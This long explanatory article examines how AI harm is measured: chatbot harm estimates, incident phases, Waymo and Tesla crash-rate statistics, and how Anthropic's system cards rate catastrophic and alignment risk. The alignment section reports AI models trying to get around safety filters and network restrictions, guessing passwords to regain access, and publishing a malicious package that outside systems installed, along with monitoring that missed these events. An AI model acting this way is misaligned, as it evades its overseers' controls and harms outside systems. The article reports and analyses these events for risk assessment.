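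Another weak point is that the estimate applies OpenAI's figures to other companies, which mattered more as OpenAI's share of users fell. Suppose the other companies had 40% of relevant conversations in the last five months of 2025 and their chatbots did not improve, so 60% of those conversations were still bad. If use grew steadily through the year, they would have had about 2.7 million relevant conversations in those months, and the year's total of bad conversations would rise from 4 million to about 5.3 million. Harm per conversation would still fall, from 0.60 to 0.44, so the classification would not change, but the improvement would be much smaller.

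Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". A recalculation from the same assumptions gives about 82% of simulated cases as mitigating and 14% as escalating, with the rest too close to call. The weight for "mitigating" is lower because the method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" when the cases give conflicting results, so the 58.6% is not the chance that conversations became safer. Even the 82% depends on the chosen error factors, which Mengesha and colleagues call rough.

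A comparison of whole years can also hide what happened within them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change, and their inputs seem to contain such a spike and reversal. The table shows three reconstructed points, with the number of users in July 2025 estimated from a straight line between the published figures.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
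|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot users per week | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations per week | 31,000 | 144,000 | 29,000 |

On these figures, bad conversations rose almost fivefold by July 2025 and then fell below their starting level, even though the number of users had increased sevenfold. The yearly totals of 2.4 and 4 million show only an increase. The 4 million total is the right figure for judging the harm done in 2025, most of which came before August. December's figure would be a better guide for forecasting 2026, provided that OpenAI's grades are accurate and other companies made similar improvements.

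None of these figures accounts for the harm that chatbots prevented. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract it, but they do not estimate how many people got help from a chatbot that they would not have found elsewhere.

### When the evidence runs out

Only two of the paper's five worked cases, self-harm and driverless cars, were classified, and the driverless car classification relied on mandatory crash reports and estimates of miles driven. The other three cases, which covered AI-enabled cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams, could not be classified.

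A falling count can be as hard to interpret as a rising one, as the cyberattack case shows. In an annual survey by the telecoms company Verizon, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 among large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which firms supplied data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, because attackers do not report them and companies may resolve them internally.

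Complaints to the FBI about investment scams rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The bureau counted mentions of AI separately only in its 2025 report, which recorded about 4,400 complaints mentioning it that year. Research cited in the paper suggests that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or consumer organisation. Harm and exposure probably both increased, but the data cannot show which grew faster. Labelling the case "unclassifiable" is useful because regulators can then see which data to collect.

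### Phases instead of rates

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a less exact measure, the phase that a type of incident has reached. It adapts the approach of health agencies during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had to act before they had reliable case numbers. The paper defines six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare, expanding rapidly without effective controls, endemic without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and made rare by controls. Endemic means that incidents continue at a persistent rate. A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase if a control stops working.

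The researchers first tried to find the phases by statistical methods, adjusting counts for reporting delays, usage and media attention. They tested this on driverless cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database correlated at only 0.123 with the number of reported collisions. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for delays raised the correlation to at most 0.199. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

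The database had no incidents in 54% of those months, although companies reported collisions throughout. Some of the mismatch is to be expected, because the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, and numbers that small fluctuate a lot by chance. But the database also missed lasting changes, including one in mid-2023 that the researchers link to Cruise's suspension. These gaps would have gone unnoticed in a field with no mandatory reports to compare against.

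The paper concludes that experts should decide the phase, using the database and their knowledge of the technology. To demonstrate this, the researchers read the driverless-car entries and identified Waymo's early testing, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. This is weak evidence that experts would succeed elsewhere, because the researchers had already seen the collision data, the events were famous, and the changes they found were in the number of cars on the road rather than the safety of each car. In a fairer test, experts who had not seen the mandatory reports would assign phases, and their answers would then be compared with those reports.

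Such judgements can spread quickly. The paper describes a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website that said deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said a study had found it happening on an industrial scale.

The paper's second case, on deepfakes, covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. There is no record of how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found that risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. The finding held when they varied the statistical settings, but those checks don't test whether the projects' popularity is a good measure of how many deepfakes reach the public.

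The paper's six-phase rules classify deepfake risk after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated." The researchers instead called it "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no outside measure that had structurally reduced the risk. Two experts could therefore agree on the trend but disagree about whether deepfakes are under control.

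## How is a failure rate worked out when use is measured?

For most AI systems, an incident count is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how much people use the system. Driverless cars are the main exception. Operators log their miles, a federal order requires them to report crashes, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. An analyst can therefore calculate a failure rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers, although experts still dispute which drivers, roads and crashes belong in the comparison.

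### The rate and its uncertainty

If a system fails *k* times over an exposure *E*, its estimated failure rate is *k / E*. For example, three failures in 10 million miles give a rate of 0.3 per million miles. The estimate needs a margin of error because a car with a true rate of 0.3 per million miles would not fail exactly three times in every 10 million miles.

The usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate. If the true rate is *r*, the expected number of failures is *μ = rE*, and the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is *μ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−μ</sup> / k!*. A 95% interval covers the values of *μ* that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. For three failures, it runs from 0.62, where the chance of three or more is 2.5%, to 8.77, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both limits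 by 10 million miles gives an interval of about 0.06 to 0.88 failures per million miles.

The top of that interval is 14 times the bottom. Thirty failures in 100 million miles would give the same rate of 0.3, but with a narrower interval of 0.20 to 0.43. Precision depends on the number of failures, so a safe system needs a very long record before anyone can measure its rate well.

A system with no failures has an estimated rate of zero, but nobody should conclude that it can't fail. The chance of no failures is *e<sup>−rE</sup>*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives −ln(0.05) / *E*, or about 3 / *E*. Ten million miles without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 0.3 per million. (This bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at the top, and its upper end is about 3.7 / *E*.)

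Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, applied this bound to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that its rate was no worse. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound after one event is 4.74 / *E*. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

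Analysts get answers sooner by counting injuries or airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths. But they have to assume that a car with fewer of these events will also cause fewer deaths, and this assumption may not hold. Cruise's good record on common collisions, for instance, did not reveal the flaw behind its worst crash.

### Takeovers, crash reports and miles

Under California's earlier rules, disengagement reports gave each company's test mileage and its number of human takeovers. Lin and colleagues note that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. A takeover may prevent a crash, or it may happen only because the driver is nervous.

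The reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Commercial services followed different rules. California has since adopted regulations that require a wider range of safety reports, so comparing figures from before and after the change would mix two different measures.

The federal crash-reporting order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025, has a different purpose. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes it as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. For systems that do all the driving, they must report every crash that involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and many less serious crashes. For driver-assistance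 systems, which need the driver's constant attention, they must report only the more serious crashes. NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report miles driven or fleet size. It warns that a company may report more crashes because its cars drive more, or because they transmit crash data automatically while a competitor has to wait for customers to complain. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes most of the driver-assistance reports to Tesla and interprets this as a reflection of Tesla's fleet size more than its risk per mile. That is plausible, but without mileage the reports cannot show whether Tesla's risk per mile is high or low.

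| Source | Purpose | What it counts | Miles included? | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's takeover reports | Describe road tests | Takeovers | Yes, for tests | One company's cars are safer than another's |
| Federal crash reports | Find defects | Crashes | No | One system crashes more often per mile than another |
| Studies of crashes per mile | Compare with human drivers | Crashes | Yes | The result holds for other companies, roads or conditions |

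Analysts who want an industry-wide rate have to estimate the missing miles. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's published mileage using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and got about 187 million driverless miles for 2025. On this basis, incidents with injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 rate would be about 4.3 using only the 49% share and about 7.4 using only the 68% share, so the rate falls either way. But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, which could explain part of the fall.

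Even when mileage is known, researchers have to make the crashes comparable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and events that were not crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

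IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. If the human rate is treated as exact, the Poisson method gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 75% for the reduction.

The choice of which crashes to count affected the result far more than chance did. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified, the same share as in the whole set, then counting all its driverless crashes would have given a rate of about 5.8 per million miles. That is roughly 45% above the human rate of about 4 per million, so Waymo would have looked more dangerous than human drivers.

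Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. They also think reading every crash description will become unsustainable as fleets grow. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, a single record for each crash and codes for the type of damage.

### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

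Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.23, though even 1.23 is less than half the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 80%, although the rates of 0.41 and 2.80 imply 85%, and the reduction in police-reported crashes as 55%.

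The newest peer-reviewed study in this series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports reductions of 85% in suspected serious injuries, 96% in crashes at intersections and 92% in crashes with pedestrians.

Waymo's website has later figures, which cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. The number of crashes and the intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, with the human rate again treated as exact.

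| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The estimate for serious injuries is the least certain because it relies on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

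Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Their total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of the five areas and reports a 100% reduction for each. Readers should not give these three results equal weight, because the zero-event bound differs among them.

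| Area | Miles | Human rate, per million miles | Highest Waymo rate not ruled out (3 / *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's zero is strong evidence of a lower rate. The Austin result is borderline, and a two-sided interval would barely include the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

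Waymo sometimes claims more certainty in its publicity than these figures support. In a September 2026 post, it called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the estimated number of injury crashes avoided, assuming one injured person per crash. The assumption is cautious, but chance alone could put the number of crashes avoided anywhere from about 810 to 870, and an error in the human rate could move it further.

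The results by crash type also help show which crashes remain. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where they would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its software probably has limited power to prevent many of those that remain.

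### The RAVE checklist

Researchers, including some from Waymo, drew up the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist for studies of this kind. Studies that follow it match the automated cars and the human benchmark on crash type, measure of exposure, location, road type and driving conditions. Waymo says its studies follow the checklist and that work is under way to turn it into an international standard.

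RAVE recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because crashes per mile rise and fall in proportion to the number of crashes. Suppose one automated car averages a million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both average 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

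A study also has to count the same thing for both groups it compares. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash should compare its rate with the second figure, because the first would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous.

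Matching locations is harder, because crash rates vary within a city. Waymo divides each city into areas and weights the human crash rate in each area *i*, *b<sub>i</sub>*, by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, *w<sub>i</sub>*. The benchmark is the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* over all areas.

The results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the human rates differ, since its own rates in the two places are similar. Following RAVE makes a comparison fairer but doesn't fill gaps in the data on human driving.

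### Objections and Waymo's replies

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than this is better than nothing but still not good enough. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect the present crash rate, and that nobody can calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

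*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the latest cars had only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, so modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. The study doesn't report separate figures for sober, attentive drivers, but they would need 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver to match Waymo's current rate.

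The results also apply only to the places and conditions studied. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo accepts that its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. The published reduction is probably too small if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, and too large if they do a smaller share.

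A driverless taxi often has nobody inside, so a crash may injure fewer people. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, are also down 82%. Empty trips add traffic too. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel out its safety benefit. Its published rates imply an even larger margin, since more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each human mile before injury crashes increased.

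Many human drivers never report their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though the share may be different in its cities. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction therefore affects the size of the benefit much more than whether there is one. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

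Minor crashes are harder to compare. IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and a 76% reduction in Phoenix. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference.

Companies can also underreport. The consumer testing organization Consumer Reports complained that the 2025 version of the federal order does little about this. Waymo says it is highly unlikely to have missed an injury or airbag crash because its cars carry many sensors and NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. This is a good argument that Waymo detects such crashes, but Cruise's false report shows that a company can know about a crash and still fail to describe it properly.

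In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to feature the most severe outcomes and moved comparisons of minor crashes to downloadable files (Waymo, 2025). It argues that severe crashes matter more and that the data on human drivers' severe crashes are more reliable. Both points are reasonable, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers is also largest for severe crashes.

Waymo allows more outside checking than its competitors do. It publishes its mileage, the federal report number of every crash it counts and the data behind its benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is the best independent check so far because its researchers classified the crashes themselves, though they still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

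A less familiar problem is that Waymo combines the records of all its software versions. It says that splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and this was true in 2023. But Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At its overall rate, that distance would have led to about 60 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate for those six months to within roughly a quarter. Waymo could now show whether its recent cars are better or worse than its earlier ones.

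None of these rates includes harm that doesn't involve a collision. Streetsblog lists cases of driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles, parking in bike lanes or passing school buses. Someone would have to count these events separately and find a human-driver rate for comparison.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla has published a simpler comparison for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 670,000 miles. Autopilot's crash rate was therefore less than a tenth of the national rate.

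The main criticism is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, while the national figure covers all roads. Suppose drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether or not they use assistance. If 90% of assisted miles and 20% of unassisted miles are on motorways, the assisted rate is 0.65 and the unassisted rate is 1.7. Assistance would then appear to prevent 62% of crashes, even though it made no difference to safety.

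Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, whereas the national figure uses crashes that police recorded, many of them less severe. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted an earlier set of Tesla's figures for road type and driver age in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, and nearly all of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

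Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids differences in vehicle age but not in roads. Drivers also decide when to switch Autopilot on and can take over when it makes a mistake, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. They are not evidence of how safely the software would drive alone, and readers can't compare them with Waymo's.

### From miles to conversations and tasks

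The same formulas work for chatbots and agents. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a week would have 30,000 severe failures weekly. To rule out a rate above one in a million, reviewers would have to check about 3 million conversations and find no severe failure.

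Only reviewed conversations count towards this bound. Waymo can include all its miles because it would almost certainly learn of a crash that set off an airbag, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice without anyone reporting it. If reviewers notice a proportion *d* of the failures in the conversations they check, the bound rises from 3 / *E* to 3 / (*dE*). In this example, reviewers who miss half of the failures would have to allow for up to 60,000 severe failures a week.

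A unit of exposure is also harder to choose for chatbots and agents than for cars. Some miles are riskier than others, as the human crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco show, but road authorities have measured many of those differences. A chatbot session can be a single question or hours of conversation, and an agent's task can last a minute or a day.

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year. In the first year, its tasks last five minutes on average and it has 10 failures. In the second year, its tasks last 50 minutes on average and it has 30 failures.

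| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million tasks | 10 | 30 |
| Failures per million hours | 120 | 36 |

The agent's failure rate tripled per task but fell 70% per hour of work. A customer deciding whether to delegate a task may care more about the per-task rate, while an engineer comparing two versions on work of different lengths may prefer the hourly rate. Neither rate accounts for whether the longer tasks also gave the agent wider permissions.

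A developer could use Waymo's weighting method by sorting conversations or tasks by subject, length and permissions, calculating a failure rate for each group, and then comparing two versions as if they had done the same mix of work. Otherwise, a new version could look worse just because users trusted it with harder tasks. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down such assumptions in an "evaluation contract" before interpreting the data.

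If a developer does not publish usage figures, outsiders can still compare the types of failure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for driverless cars by comparing their mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which requires no mileage data. For a chatbot, a similar study might show that medical errors had fallen from 20% to 10% of reported failures. But medical errors could still have become more common per conversation if other failures had grown even faster.

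Human benchmarks are even scarcer. Police and insurers record crashes by human drivers, but nobody keeps comparable records of bad advice from friends or mistakes by office assistants. An evaluator can compare a chatbot with its previous version or with a competitor, but would need a new study to compare it with the people whose help it replaces.

The Poisson intervals also assume that failures are independent. One software fault can cause several car crashes, but most crashes also depend on local traffic and other drivers. Linked failures can make the interval far too narrow, so an evaluator should count a cluster of them, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, as one event and report its size separately.

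## How do developers and outside reviewers reach an overall verdict?

Safety reviewers have to combine failure rates, test scores, incidents and expert opinions into a single statement, such as "the risk is very low". Each failure rate covers only one kind of failure, and the findings have no common unit, so reviewers need a rule for combining them. Two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same findings.

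### Averages, worst scores and thresholds

Suppose a reviewer scores a system on three aspects of safety, each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The reviewer could average the three scores, use the lowest, or require each to reach a threshold such as 50.

| Scores | Average | Worst score | Every score at least 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 20 | 67 | 20 | No |
| 90, 90, 49 | 76 | 49 | No |
| 60, 60, 50 | 57 | 50 | Yes |

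Averaging scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable when a chatbot is a little worse on tax questions and a little better on travel, but not when one weakness is enough to cause a disaster. An agent that refuses every request about weapons can still delete a hospital's records. The worst-score rule suits such cases because it deliberately judges a system by its worst score, but one badly measured score can then decide the verdict.

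A threshold is useful for decisions such as whether to release a model, but it doesn't show how far a score is above or below it. Raising the lowest score from 20 to 49 doesn't change the verdict, but raising it to 50 does. The system in the last row passes with an average of 57, while the one above it fails with an average of 76.

A system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model, can contain equally awkward findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes experts' ratings of how much the model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. The scale runs from 0, no more useful than a textbook, to 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts gave the model a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it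 a 0. The average is 2 and the highest rating is 3. Anthropic instead emphasized that no expert had yet rated any model at 4. That threshold is relevant to whether the model could replace a top expert, but the gap between 3 and 0 suggests that the rating depends heavily on who is using the model.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports a separate verdict on each catastrophic risk instead of a single safety score. Anthropic reaches these verdicts under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for such risks.

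For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Each test also has its own mark. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two virology tasks where the mark was 0.80. It also designed DNA that evaded at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens, where the mark was all ten. Anthropic reports the highest score that any saved version of the model reached on each test, which makes sense because the thresholds concern what the model can do at its best. It treats Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

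These marks depend partly on test software and definitions, both of which can change. When Anthropic updated the software for a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and the earlier Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. The definition of "high concern" on the DNA test also differs between the two cards. In July it meant evading every screening method for at least one pathogen, and in September it meant meeting all the criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically.

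In automated tests for the higher threshold, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, which had not crossed it. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker of the two, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, where it was silent for the last eight hours. If both models had a one-in-three chance of finishing each run, Mythos 5 would still finish its one run and Opus 5 would fail to finish either of its two about 15% of the time.

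The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 5* that no competent user would let a model sit idle for eight hours in such an expensive project. The objection is strong because the threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could achieve with the model. It undermines the ranking of the two models more than the verdict, since a model about level with Mythos 5 would probably also fall short of the threshold.

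Anthropic's verdict on whether a model could automate AI research depends even more on judgement. It used to rely on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them was clearly below the threshold. But Opus 5 exceeded the top human marks on all but two, so Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them, and on internal measures of research speed that it publishes only in part. As a result, outsiders can no longer check most of the evidence that Opus 5 is below the threshold.

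### The alignment verdict

Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk for Opus 5 by comparing the model with earlier ones. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated "very low", and its behaviour looked no more worrying. Anthropic therefore gave it the same rating, but added that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. This method saves work, but any mistake in one verdict carries over to the next.

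Some of the evidence came from use by Anthropic's own staff. Monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. One early version lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). An agent's task can take hundreds of completions, so the rate per task can be much higher. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt, about 2% of tasks will include one.

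Anthropic judged that these attempts did not pose a significant risk, because Opus 5 was only trying to complete its task and Anthropic's catastrophe scenarios involve something closer to deliberate sabotage. But the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests that summer also happened while models were trying to complete their tasks. In the break-in that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Mythos 5's rate of minor attempts in staff use was comparable to Opus 5's, so that rate didn't predict the break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe either.

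The overall verdict takes little account of customer use, because developers publish a system card with the model, before most customers have used it. In the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the evidence from real work comes from Anthropic's staff. The verdict also covers only catastrophic harm. Anthropic found that Opus 5 made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that does not affect a "very low" rating for alignment risk. A reader who treats the rating as a summary of the system's whole safety record will miss the failures that customers are most likely to encounter.

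### From "very low" to "low"

Until August 2026, Anthropic's label for this risk stayed at "very low" while the risk rose, so readers who saw only the label would have missed the increases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", partly because the model was more capable and worked more independently. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

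Anthropic changed the rating in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised it to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's models, whereas each system card updates the assessment for a new release. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the same rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

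A verdict can go out of date quickly. The Opus 5 card is dated 24 July, the day the first three break-ins were discovered. Its list of new evidence on alignment does not include them, presumably because Anthropic had already finished the assessment. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's in-depth analysis as still in progress. The harsher analysis of those incidents came out on 9 September, after both "low" verdicts.

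The worst events, which occurred in a handful of test runs, changed the assessment of a whole family of models. They also gave Anthropic a reason to trust its monitoring less, and that alone can justify a higher rating.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 1% chance of a severe hidden flaw, and that monitoring would reveal such a flaw 95% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the estimated chance of a flaw falls to about 0.05%. If the reviewer then learns that monitoring would have revealed the flaw only half the time, the estimate rises tenfold to about 0.5%, although the reviewer has learned nothing new about the model's behaviour.

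In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's routine checks missed the break-ins, although the company argues that it would probably notice if its models were badly misaligned. He thinks "low" is the right rating because so much about the argument is uncertain. That seems reasonable, and it is a better defence of the change than the severity of the incidents alone.

### Adding up risks in words

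Mowshowitz also describes how the August report combines its findings. Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected after safeguards have had their effect. It divides most of that risk by the kind of misalignment involved, such as known problems, unknown ones that affect most of a model's behaviour, and unknown ones that appear only in certain contexts. For each kind *i*, the expected harm is the probability *p* that it exists, times the harm *h* it would cause, times the share *u* that safeguards would fail to prevent:

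*risk = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × h<sub>i</sub> × u<sub>i</sub>*.

This rule is better than averaging for rare catastrophes, because a low risk of one kind can't cancel a high risk of another. The total also can't be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic rated one part of the risk "low", which rules out "very low" for the whole. He is right if the labels mean the same thing throughout.

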